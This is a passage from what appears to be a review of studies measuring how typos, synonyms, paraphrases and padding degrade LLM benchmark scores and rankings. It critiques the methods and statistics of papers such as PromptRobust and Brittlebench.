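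Moradi and Samwald conclude that the models are generally more sensitive to character edits than to word edits, but this depends on which edits are included in the average. When the models sorted questions by type, replacing one word with a synonym lowered their scores by an average of 18.4 points, changing the word order lowered them by 15.3, and deleting a word lowered them by 15.0. Repeated words, wrong verb forms, changed tenses and negations lowered them by only 2 to 3 points. Without those four types of edit, word edits would have lowered scores on this task by an average of 16.2 points, compared with 14.6 for character edits.

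The figures for synonyms and deletions are less certain than the others. They come from the 200 texts per dataset that annotators checked by hand, while the clean scores come from the whole test set. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and a score on 200 texts has a margin of error of about six points. A drop of 18 points is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the three most harmful edits is uncertain.

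Even a checked synonym can sound unnatural. In one published failure, RoBERTa mistook "What is the diam of a golf game ball?" for a request for a definition instead of a distance. Few people would write that question, so the error is weak evidence of how the model handles synonyms people use.

Twenty people made 600 judgements of the edits that should be safe and 400 of the riskier ones, always with the original text beside the edited one. This helps them notice a change in meaning, but a person who has just read "diameter" also understands "diam" more easily than one who has not. People found 94 per cent of the safe edits understandable, and that figure may be too high for texts read on their own.

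### Open questions and a reward model

Wang and colleagues tested how noise affects answers to open questions, because labels and short answers may not show the damage it does to a longer reply. They kept 1,000 of about 5,600 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, using the length of one model's answers to avoid questions with a short, fixed answer. They misspelled words, swapped words or substituted synonyms at their three levels, nominally 10, 20 and 33 per cent of the sentence. A reward model scored the helpfulness of each answer, and they reported the relative drop in that score.

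Their models include several stages of training. Llama-7B and Llama2-7B are base models, which have only learned to continue text. Alpaca-7B is Llama-7B after further training on example answers, and Beaver-7B has also had training on human preferences between answers. Llama2-chat-7B has had both kinds. The table averages the relative drop, in per cent, over the three operators:

| Model | Reward on clean questions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
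|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 22.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 12.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | 37.2 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 13.4 |
| Beaver-7B | 43.2 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 17.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 50.2 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 60.8 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 8.8 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness tends to decrease with this further training, and they repeat the claim in their 2025 journal version. The table supports it at level 3, but at level 1, the lightest level, Alpaca and Llama2-chat lost less than their base models. Level 1 is the better guide to ordinary use because level 3 includes misspellings so heavy that hardly anyone would type them.

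The percentages also depend on where the reward model's scale puts zero, which is arbitrary because the model learns from rankings of answers. Adding 20 to every score would leave the rankings unchanged but reduce the overall drops of Llama and Alpaca from 7.8 per cent each to 4.1 and 5.1 per cent. The losses in points would stay the same, at 1.8 for Llama, 2.9 for Alpaca and 4.7 for Beaver. These fit the conclusion better than the percentages do, although Llama's answers were poor to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall. Beaver's answers to the most heavily misspelled questions still scored 28.4, compared with 15.7 for Llama's.

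Beaver's loss may be overstated because the questions were chosen by the length of Beaver's own answers. If the reward model gives higher scores to long answers, the test contains many questions to which Beaver happened to give a long, high-scoring answer. Any rewording would then tend to produce a shorter, lower-scoring one, even if the edit did no harm.

The conclusion also applies only to helpfulness. A second model scored how harmful the answers were, and the two families differed on this score. It rose by 6.2 per cent on average for Llama2-7B but by only 0.3 per cent for Llama2-chat-7B. It rose by about 7.5 per cent for Alpaca and Beaver and fell slightly for Llama-7B.

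### Worse answers or a disturbed scorer

The reward model reads the question together with the answer, and after an edit it reads the edited question. A lower score could therefore mean a worse answer or a scorer that the damaged question has confused. Let *x* be the clean question and *x′* the edited one, *y* and *y′* the model's answers to them, and *R* the reward. Then

*R(x, y) − R(x′, y′) = [R(x, y) − R(x, y′)] + [R(x, y′) − R(x′, y′)].*

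The first bracket is the loss in quality when both answers are scored against the original question. The second is the change in score from showing the scorer a different question. Wang and colleagues report only the sum. Scoring *y′* once more beside the clean question would separate the two parts without requiring new answers.

The printed examples suggest that both parts matter. Asked "what is the meaning of veronica in english?", Beaver replied that it is a female given name of Latin origin meaning "true image", and the reward was 42.3. When a faulty synonym replacement changed "of" to "that", Beaver gave the same meaning and origin, but the reward fell by about a quarter, to 31.9. The second answer is shorter, which may explain some of the drop, but it is not a quarter less helpful.

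Other answers did get worse. In response to a prompt containing "vejonica", Beaver described a village in Serbia. A badly misspelled question about tools against computer crime produced the reply "Nine hoops are used in a game of croquet." Both answers are clearly useless, even without a reward model to score them.

A sensible reply can also receive a low reward. When Llama2-chat-7B was given a question about crossing the "rainbow bridge" with nearly every word damaged, its reply first requested the correct spelling, then offered a guess that the question was about a railway crossing. The whole reply scored 35, compared with 73 for its answer to the clean question. A person might also have asked what the writer meant, and a test that counts such a request as a failure rewards guessing.

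The size of the drops suggests which explanation matters more for each kind of noise. At level 3, swapped words lowered the reward of Llama2-chat-70B by 1.9 per cent and synonyms by 2.7 per cent. Unless the two brackets cancel out, these edits had little effect on the scorer, but drops this small could still come entirely from it. Misspellings lowered the same model's reward by 21.5 per cent, and answers like the one about croquet make it likely that much of this drop came from worse answers.

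### Edits to the instruction

*PromptRobust*, by Zhu and colleagues, edits the instruction, whereas the experiments above all edit the material that the model has to judge or the question it has to answer. It treats the input as a pair [*P*, *x*], where *P* is an instruction such as "classify the sentiment of this text" and *x* is one item from a dataset. It then searches for the single edit of *P* that most harms the model's performance across all the items.

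A typo in the instruction is repeated with every item, so its effect doesn't average out within a run the way the effects of separate typos in the items do. Suppose one typo in twenty is harmful and makes the model fail on half of what it would otherwise get right. If every item has its own typo, the model loses about 2.5 per cent of its correct answers in each run. If the typo is in the instruction, the model loses nothing in nineteen runs out of twenty and half its correct answers in the other. The average loss is the same, but a tester who tries five random typos in an instruction will probably miss the harmful one, whereas a search will find it.

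The results of *PromptRobust* are as uneven as this example suggests. The two attacks that replace words caused average relative drops in performance of 31 and 33 per cent. Translated instructions lowered performance by 22 per cent, the two character attacks by 21 and 17 per cent, and added sentences by 12 and 11 per cent. The standard deviations were at least as large as nearly all these averages. The drop varied more between models than between attacks, from 8 per cent for UL2, a Google model, to 69 per cent for Vicuna, an early chatbot. Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the average drop from about 33 to 21 per cent, perhaps because the examples show the task even when the instruction is damaged.

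These figures are out of date, since the models are from 2023 or earlier, and they come from a search for the worst wording. Zhu and colleagues also attacked the three instructions of each type that had worked best on clean data. Some of those had probably done well on that sample by luck, so any rewording would have scored a little lower.

GPT-4's performance dropped by 8 per cent on average, but this doesn't show how it would have done against its own worst-case instructions. The search was too expensive to run on GPT-4, so Zhu and colleagues gave it the instructions that had worked against ChatGPT. Instructions transferred in this way did little harm to other models either. The ones that were worst for ChatGPT lowered UL2's performance by at most 8 per cent on average, whichever attack had produced them.

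(Some older papers refer to this study as "PromptBench". As *PromptBench* notes, the later software library took over the name.)

Zhu and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat versions generally handled damaged instructions better. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that instruction-tuned models often lost at least as many points as base models when typos affected the questions and solved examples. Both results could be right, because training a model to follow instructions may help it recover a damaged instruction without helping it read a damaged question. The difference could also come from the methods, since Zhu and colleagues used a worst-case search and Zhao and colleagues used random edits. Applying the same random edits first to the instructions and then to the questions, with the same pairs of models, would separate the two explanations.

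### Remedies for a damaged instruction

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, compared ways to limit this damage. They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large, a smaller Google model, on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a text answers a question, and whether a film review is positive. Each task had six instructions. The researchers searched for the most harmful edits to each instruction, without changing common words or the names of the possible answers.

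They tried four kinds of remedy:

- **Self-denoising:** the model receives the damaged instruction with a few examples of repaired ones and writes a clean version. It can repeat this up to five times, and Agrawal and colleagues also trained a version specially for the task.
- **Ensembling:** the model writes five versions of the instruction, answers each item with all five, and the majority decides.
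- **Representation alignment:** extra training brings the model's internal vectors for a damaged instruction closer to those for the clean one.
- **Perplexity smoothing:** a program replaces the ten most influential words one after another, keeping the versions that GPT-2 finds most predictable.

The table shows the relative drop in accuracy, in per cent, that remained with each remedy:

| Remedy | Character edits | Word edits |
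|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0 | 18.2 |
| Ensembling | 3.7 | 13.0 |
| Representation alignment | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| Self-denoising, once | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Self-denoising, specially trained and repeated | 3.0 | 7.2 |

Self-denoising without any training removed about four fifths of the damage from character edits but only about a quarter of the damage from word edits, perhaps because misspellings are easier to detect and correct. The error in "Evaluane the sentiment" is obvious, and so is the intended word, but "Estimating the emotion of the given text" contains no misspelling and nearly makes sense. Perplexity smoothing increased the damage from both kinds of edit, probably because the most predictable wording is not necessarily the one that describes the task.

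The specially trained version did best overall, cutting the average drop by 59 per cent. Its training data came from other tasks but included both attacks used in the test, so it may work less well against other edits. It also lowered accuracy on clean instructions from 80.1 to 79.1 per cent, whereas ordinary self-denoising lowered it only to 80.0.

If the search ran against the models without any remedy, the measured gains may overstate how well the remedies work. The search picks wordings that are unusually bad for one model, so almost any rewording might help. But perplexity smoothing also changes the wording and it failed, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. A stricter test would repeat the search with each remedy in place.

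A developer can repair an instruction once and reuse it for every later request, but each user's question would need its own repair. A model that tries to correct a question may also change what the user asked. Agrawal and colleagues tested only instructions, and only on tasks with two possible answers, so their results don't show whether self-denoising is safe for questions.

### When the test item is wrong

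*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tests how edits to students' answers affect a model's grading. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 graded short answers to science questions by comparing them with a reference answer. On unedited answers, it agreed with the human grade 76 per cent of the time when the only choices were correct and incorrect. Deng and colleagues then introduced typos, scanning errors, synonyms, paraphrases and extra words. Synonyms lowered the model's reliability most, while paraphrases made almost no difference or helped slightly.

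The abstract presents this as a weakness of the model, describing it as "sensitive to synonym substitutions". But one of the two failures in the appendix suggests a fault in the test. A student had to say what happens when a switch closes, and the reference answer was "The motor will run." The student wrote "The motor will go on", which the model marked correct. The synonym program changed this to "The alarm will go off", which the model marked incorrect. That grade is right, since the reference answer doesn't mention an alarm, but the expected grade was still "correct", so the test counted an error. Deng and colleagues note that the substitution had changed the meaning.

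The other case is less clear. The student had explained that topaz is the hardest mineral because none of the tools could scratch it. After the substitutions, the explanation included "it cannot get scratched by none others them same materials". Rejecting this answer is defensible, but the model's stated reason was that the student had named quartz, which appears nowhere in the text. Both the test item and the model's reasoning were therefore faulty, and a count of right and wrong grades would not show this.

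Two selected cases can't show how much of the overall drop comes from faulty items. But the harmless paraphrases suggest that the synonym program was at fault, because a good paraphrase also replaces words. A program that rewrites the whole sentence can choose words that fit together, but one that replaces each word separately can replace a motor with an alarm.

Deng and colleagues could check this by asking people to grade the edited answers without seeing the originals. If the model's grades matched the new human grades as often as they had matched the old ones, the apparent weakness would come from the test. This check matters more for grading than for most tasks, because small differences in wording often determine whether an answer is correct.

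### Measuring how far a paraphrase departs from the original

Synonyms and paraphrases have no natural rate, even when they keep the meaning. An experimenter can count how often people mistype words because words have a standard spelling, but questions have no standard wording. Someone who asks "On how many days is the nurse at work?" instead of "On how many days does the nurse work?" has not made an error, so a tester has no error rate to copy.

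A tester can still measure the distance between two wordings, but the common measures give conflicting results. The next table compares four versions of the earlier question, "How many days a week does the nurse work if she rests on Sunday and Monday?" "Words lost" counts how many of the original 16 words are missing from the new version. "Word edits" is the edit distance, counted in words instead of letters. The last column concerns syntactic distance, the number of changes needed to turn one version's grammatical tree into the other's.

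| New version | Answer | Words lost | Word edits | Grammatical structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ...if she relaxes on Sunday and Monday? | five | 1 | 1 | same |
| ...if she rests on Sunday or Monday? | probably six | 1 | 1 | same |
| If she rests on Sunday and Monday, how many days a week does the nurse work? | five | 0 | 14 | clauses in a new order |
| The nurse takes Sunday and Monday off. On how many days of the week is she at work? | five | 4 | 18 | two sentences |

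Moving the clause to the front counts as no change under the first measure but as a nearly complete rewrite under the second, so a "30 per cent paraphrase" is meaningless unless the measure is named. None of the three measures distinguishes a harmless change, such as "relaxes", from one that changes the answer, such as "or".

Embedding similarity, which compares the vectors that a language model gives the original and edited texts, is meant to capture meaning. Agrawal and colleagues found that edited instructions did more damage when they were less similar to the originals, with a correlation of −0.70 for character edits and −0.55 for word edits. Squaring these correlations shows that similarity accounts for about half of the variation in damage from character edits and less than a third of the variation from word edits.

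The stronger result for character edits may come from the circularity described earlier. Misspellings probably disturb both the model that computes the vectors and the model under test, so low similarity can predict damage even when a person would see no change in meaning.

A tester can also set the intensity in the program that does the rewriting. Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* with the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector, which rephrases benchmark questions and has a parameter that sets how strongly it distorts them. At a moderate setting, the performance of 26 models on MMLU fell by an average of 2.15 per cent, and the change was statistically significant for 20 of them. Larger models and those with higher scores on the original questions tended to lose more, and Cohen-Inger and colleagues suggest that such models may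 rely too much on fixed wordings.

That is possible, but models with higher scores also have more correct answers to lose. Small losses also easily reach statistical significance on MMLU because it has about 14,000 questions. If a rewording flips one answer in ten, a net loss of about half a percentage point is enough to be significant.

A parameter like this is a nominal setting, much like the word rate of a typo program. It makes a series of levels easy to produce, but the same value may barely change one question and completely rewrite another. Two rewriting programs with the same setting may also change a question by different amounts. The later version of *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* uses three rephrasing models and two datasets, so readers can check whether a result depends on one program's style. Testers should also measure how far the finished questions are from the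 originals, as they would measure the realized rate of typos.

A drop in accuracy after rephrasing does not by itself show that a model has memorized the benchmark. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two models with 7 billion parameters were less accurate on paraphrased science questions, and gave memorization and brittleness as possible reasons. Repeating the test on questions written after the models were trained would help separate the two explanations, because the models can't have memorized those questions. An equally large drop would then point to brittleness or faulty paraphrases. A cleaning step removed formatting errors from the paraphrases and was meant to preserve their meaning, so faulty paraphrases are less likely but still possible.

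Romanou and colleagues found that machine-written paraphrases sometimes raise scores, so the direction of the change isn't certain either. Using a single paraphrase per question would hide this variation. A tester could instead write ten for each question, have people check that the answer is still the same, and report accuracy separately for paraphrases close to the original wording and those further from it, along with how much scores vary among the ten. To decide how far the paraphrases should depart from the original, the tester could ask a group of people to phrase the same request and measure how much their wordings differ.

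## Whole benchmarks rerun under many kinds of noise

Developers often choose between models by their benchmark scores, so it matters whether noise changes those scores or the models' ranking. *Brittlebench*, by Romanou and colleagues, tests this on a larger scale than the experiments above, with 15 edits and eight benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, GPQA, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematics) and LogiQA (logic). The other two are HumanEval (writing code) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

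The main results cover Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, three Llama models and three Qwen3 models. For the open models, the program compared the probabilities of the answer options. The commercial models had to reply with only the letter of an option. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it handles noise when it reasons for longer.

### The default settings

| Group | Edit | Default setting |
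|---|---|---|
| Word manipulation | Typos | 50% chance for each word, then 50% for each character |
| | Runs of spaces | 10% chance after each character, 1 to 10 spaces |
| | Splitting or merging words | 30% chance for each word |
| | Deleting stop words, adding spaces around punctuation | no adjustable rate |
| Padding | Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks | five at each end |
| Augmentation | Persona, emotional phrase or added paraphrase | once per prompt |
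| Paraphrasing | New words, new structure or free rewording | once per prompt |

The typo setting is very heavy, with the same two probabilities as the mid level of Zéroe, the benchmark by Eger and Benz. If the draws are independent, the program damages about half the words in a text and a quarter of its characters. That is about five times the share of words that the French benchmark damages at its high level. The runs of spaces are just as unnatural, since they break up about a third of all five-letter words. A drop in score at these settings is therefore a poor estimate of the drop that ordinary typing would cause.

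In the check described earlier, 99.8 per cent of the judged cases kept the information needed for the answer. Three experts also judged a smaller sample and agreed with one another in 89 per cent of cases. However, the judges saw each damaged question beside the original, which makes the damaged one easier to read. The check also left out runs of spaces, the edit that harmed Claude Opus 4.5 most.

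### How far the scores fell

The table shows the drop in points on the multiple-choice benchmarks when the prompt contains no solved examples. The second column gives the average drop over the six word edits, and the other columns give the drop from the most harmful edit in each group.

| Model | Word edits, average | Word edits, worst | Padding, worst | Augmentation, worst | Paraphrase, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
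| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.2 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.5 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.8 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Each worst-edit figure is the largest drop in its group after averaging each edit over the six benchmarks, so it overstates the typical loss. Claude's 6.49-point drop comes from runs of spaces, whereas it lost 4.28 points with typos and only 0.19 with spaces around punctuation. Taking the largest drop also tends to produce higher figures for groups with more edits, because six edits have more chances than three to produce a large drop. The settings aren't matched either, so the table can't show that word edits are more harmful than paraphrases in general.

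The averages are uncertain because they cover only six benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks 10,000 times and got 95 per cent intervals of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude's worst word edit and 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5's. These intervals overlap too much to show whether GPT-5 is more sensitive to word edits than Claude.

All twelve edits outside the padding group lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, while padding changed it by less than a point. One of the twelve, adding spaces around punctuation, lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. GPT-5 may be unusually sensitive to small changes, or the clean and padded runs may have shared a setting that the other runs lacked. A second clean run, made together with the edited ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

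Padding did much more harm to most of the open models than to the commercial ones. Adding five quotation marks to each end of the prompt halved Llama 3.1 8B's score. Three other open models, from the Mistral, Phi and Gemma families, lost between 8 and 18 points on three of the benchmarks under the padding that hurt each of them most. Users rarely type such padding, but software that assembles prompts might add stray characters.

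Scores fell most on HumanEval. Averaged over the word edits, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 47.56 to 1.83 and Qwen3-32B's from 37.20 to 0.92. Romanou and colleagues explain that the models copied the damage into their code, for example by writing "return numbe r", which won't run. HumanEval prompts contain code that the model must continue, so a noise operator for this benchmark should treat that code as a protected string. The drops are weak evidence that the models had stopped understanding the task.

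On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.05 to 20.47 but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by only 4.5 points. Adding personas and similar text raised Llama's score by 11.8 points.

### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

A model's answers vary between questions, because some are harder than others, and between versions of the same question. Romanou and colleagues measure how much of the variation comes from each source. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For question *i*, *pᵢ* is the share of versions that the model answers correctly, and *m* is the average of these shares over all questions.

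The variance among the versions of one question is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is zero if the model always gets the question right or always gets it wrong. The variance of all the answers together is *m*(1 − *m*). Subtracting the average variance within questions from this total leaves the average of *pᵢ*² minus *m*², which is the variance of *pᵢ* between questions. Therefore

*m(1 − m) = variance of pᵢ between questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).*

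The first part reflects difficulty and the second reflects sensitivity to the prompt. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. An invented example with four questions in four versions shows the calculation:

| Question | Clean | Typo | Padding | Paraphrase | Share right | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
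| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |

Nine of the 16 answers are right, so *m* is 0.5625 and the total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375, or 0.246. The average variance within questions is 0.109, which is 44 per cent of the total, and this share is the brittleness score. The remaining variance, 0.137, comes from differences in difficulty between questions.

The score is related to how often answers flip between right and wrong. For two randomly chosen versions of the same question, the chance that the model gets one right and the other wrong is about twice the variance within questions (slightly more when there are few versions). If a model has 50 per cent accuracy and a brittleness score of one half, about a quarter of the questions flip between two random versions. The score does not show whether the edits lower accuracy overall, because it would be the same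 if question C were wrong in its clean version and right after two of the edits.

The brittleness score was roughly 50 per cent for most of the open models and lower, but still above 25 per cent, for the commercial models. A harsher set of edits would raise these scores, so readers can use them to compare models tested on *Brittlebench*, but they don't measure a fixed property of any one model.

### Why the brittleness score can be too high

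Each model answered each version only once, so the calculation counts any random variation in a model's answers as sensitivity to the prompt. A model with a 90 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, regardless of wording, would have a brittleness score of about 94 per cent, because its answers to the 16 versions of a question (one clean and 15 edited) would still sometimes differ. The score is therefore an upper limit on the effect of the prompt.

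This problem mainly affects the commercial models. For the open models, Romanou and colleagues compare the probabilities of the options, which should give the same result every time.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) indicates how large the random part can be. It ran systems repeatedly on the same questions and split the variance in the results by source. Differences between whole runs explained only about 1 per cent of the variance, but about a quarter remained after accounting for the task, the question, the system and the amount of text generated. Much of that quarter probably comes from single answers that change from one run to the next. The quarter is close to the brittleness score of the commercial models, although the two studies calculate the total differently and used different models.

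The score can also rise simply because a model gets most questions right. Suppose three models each take 100 questions, and each has ten unstable questions that it answers correctly in half of the versions:

| Always right | Always wrong | Unstable | Accuracy | Total variance | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 50% | 0.25 | 10% |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.09 | 28% |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 95% | 0.0475 | 53% |

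The models are equally unstable, but the most accurate one has a brittleness score five times that of the least accurate. The more accurate models have fewer questions they always get wrong, so their total variance is smaller and the same ten questions make up more of it. When comparing brittleness scores, it therefore helps to look also at the within-question variance before it is divided by the total.

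Romanou and colleagues see such an effect in MMLU and GPQA, where edits account for over half the variance. They suggest that many models have reached a similar level on these benchmarks, so they differ mainly in robustness. That is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and a model that is guessing may change its answer after any small edit, which would also make the edits' share of the variance high. Calculating this share separately for strong and weak models would show which explanation fits GPQA better.

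### More edits and pairs of edits

Romanou and colleagues also raised the number of edits per prompt for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased, as in the typo sweeps described earlier. Extra spaces and line breaks had little effect or made scores fluctuate, while adding more quotation marks caused sharper drops. Testing only one amount of extra whitespace could therefore give an unusually good or bad result.

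Pairs of edits did more damage than single ones. On MMLU, some combinations lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45 per cent, and a second edit rarely offset the damage from the first. The order of the edits also mattered. Splitting words before adding typos creates more and shorter words for the typos to hit, while splitting afterwards breaks up words that are already misspelled.

Real messages often contain several kinds of error, so testing combinations makes sense. But the check of whether questions kept their meaning covered only single edits, each already at a heavy setting, so some of the 45 per cent may come from questions that people could not read either. Testing pairs of edits at low rates, and comparing each pair's loss with the sum of the two separate losses, would show whether ordinary errors make each other's effects worse.

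### A small benefit from written reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers, helped only slightly. Romanou and colleagues tried it with Claude Opus 4.5 on clean questions and on questions with typos, deleted stop words or extra spaces:

| | Clean | Edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With written reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

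Reasoning reduced the drop by 0.41 points, or about 15 per cent. The paper gives 17 per cent, apparently because it divides by the smaller drop. The difference is statistically significant, but the test was large enough to detect very small effects. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the reasoning about two points lower out of 100 when the question contained edits, so noise may disturb the reasoning that is supposed to correct for it. One model is not enough to show what reasoning does in general, and the next section includes a test of GPT-5.4's reasoning mode.

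Without written reasoning, Claude scored 92.0 per cent on clean questions in this analysis but 78.64 in the main results, and the three edits lowered its score by an average of 2.8 points here but 5.1 there. This analysis pools all the questions, so the large MMLU set counts most, and it leaves out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer from the reply. If those omissions explain much of the difference, some of the drop in the main results came from replies in the wrong format rather than wrong answers.

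### Whether noise changes the ranking

*Brittlebench* reports that a single edit changes the ranking of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases. This figure counts every change, including swaps between two models with nearly equal scores. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, measures how large the changes were. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94.

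Without solved examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Typos therefore changed the ranking about as much as three swaps between neighbours would. With a few solved examples, rankings were more stable, and the correlation for typos rose to 0.95.

Some models would swap ranks even if all were equally robust. The table gives the chance that two models, each scoring about 50 per cent, change order between two tests. In the third column, each test uses a fresh sample of questions. In the last column, both tests use the same questions, and the edits change a random 10 per cent of each model's answers, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

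| Questions | Gap between the models | Fresh questions | Same questions, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 point | 44% | 31% |
| 500 | 2 points | 30% | 16% |
| 500 | 5 points | 3% | 1% |
| 14,000 | 1 point | 2% | 0.4% |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025, not the Wang of the reward-model study) provides the rule of thumb behind the third column. For many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for accuracy *p* on *n* questions. At 50 per cent accuracy on 500 questions, this gives 2.2 points. The last column is closer to *Brittlebench*, which uses the same questions before and after each edit. A flip rate of 10 per cent is realistic, since 9.3 per cent of Gemma-3-4B's answers flipped at the high level of the French benchmark.

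The six models are close enough for this to matter. The published tables contain two sets of clean scores for them:

- In one set, the averages are 46.9, 47.6, 48.7, 54.8, 56.2 and 58.4. With these gaps, random flips would change the ranking about 70 per cent of the time on a benchmark of 500 questions, and about 4 per cent of the time on one of 14,000.
- In the other set, the averages range from 43.5 to 81.5 and most of the gaps are wider. The chance on 500 questions is then about 30 per cent.

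The ranking results probably come from the first set, because line breaks disturb the ranking most and it is in that set that they do the most harm. These chances are rough, since gaps on a single benchmark differ from gaps between averages, but they show that random flips alone could produce a figure like 63 per cent on the smaller benchmarks. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, a change of order is much more likely to reflect a real difference in robustness.

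Some of the differences between models are too large for random flips to explain. In the second set of scores, for example, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points and Qwen3-32B's by only 4.6. The claim that padding can change how models rank is therefore much better supported than the claim that typos can.

Qwen3-4B averages 47.6 per cent in one of the two sets of scores and 75.7 in the other, which moves it from well below Llama 3.3 70B to well above it. The way of posing or scoring the questions probably changed between the two sets, and that change affected the scores more than any of the 15 edits did.

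### Other studies of ranking

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that equivalent versions of an instruction changed both models' scores and their ranking. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites it as finding that 15 of 25 tasks had a pair of paraphrases that produced negatively correlated rankings. Like the effects of typos in an instruction, the effects of rewording don't average out across the questions in a run.

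*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased benchmark questions and compared 34 models. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original wording, and one did better. For the other five, the original score fell within the range of their scores on the paraphrases. The ranking of the models still stayed largely the same.

This does not necessarily contradict the 63 per cent. If the 34 models formed 17 neighbouring pairs and the two models in each pair swapped places, every model's rank would change, but the rank correlation would still be 0.995. When many models differ widely in ability, the overall order can be stable even if close competitors swap places, and those swaps matter to a developer choosing between the top two models.

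The wording of a grading prompt can also change a ranking when the models' answers stay the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a language model grade the answers of four models, using five versions of the prompt. When it judged whether answers to reading questions were correct, 43.3 per cent of rank positions changed between versions. GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth. The agreement between rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.18, meaning about 59 per cent of model pairs kept their order, compared with 50 per cent for random rankings.

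However, each of these rankings used only 100 samples, so two models of nearly equal quality would easily swap places from one set of samples to another. The study averaged its results over three separate sets, which makes the average more reliable but doesn't make any single ranking more precise.

### Paired tests, repeated runs and several seeds

A paired test compares two models question by question. To test whether typos hurt model A more than model B, an experimenter subtracts the score B loses to typos from the score A loses on each question, averages the differences and compares the average with its standard error. This measures the difference in robustness directly, whereas a change in rank also depends on how close the models' scores were without typos. Pairing cancels out much of the variation between questions because similar models tend to do badly on the same ones.

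Wang's example uses HumanEval's 164 questions and models that score about 50 per cent. Without pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Pairing reduces this to about 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps so much because, in most of the comparisons, randomness in the models' answers added more noise than the choice of questions did.

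Running the clean questions repeatedly shows how many answers flip without any edit. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) uses several answers to the same prompt to estimate the chance that a model gets it right. An experimenter could do this for the clean and edited versions of each question, then remove the part of the brittleness score that is due to chance. It is better to estimate this random variation from individual questions than from the total scores of a few runs. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the question-level estimate had about 1/500 of the variance.

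*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates the variation caused by random sampling from the variation caused by wording. It asks each question ten times in one wording with different random seeds, then once in each of 30 wordings at temperature zero. A noise test could use the same design, with edited versions of the question in place of the 30 wordings.

Repeating the clean run would add nothing for the open models in *Brittlebench*, because their answers would not change. Running the noisy version with several random seeds would be more useful, since each seed damages different words. If rankings from two typo seeds differ as often as the clean ranking differs from a noisy one, the reordering depends largely on which words the program changed. New random edits barely changed the average accuracy in Lee and Lee's Korean test, but that test had over 35,000 questions.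 The variation would be much larger on a set of 500.

Using more seeds cannot correct for a poorly chosen noise rate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) distinguishes random sources of error, such as the sample of questions, from fixed choices, such as the scoring method. Averaging within one design reduces only the random errors. The 50 per cent typo rate in *Brittlebench* is a fixed choice, so using a hundred seeds would estimate the damage at that rate very precisely without showing how much damage occurs at 5 per cent.

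## Experiments inside the model on why small edits do damage

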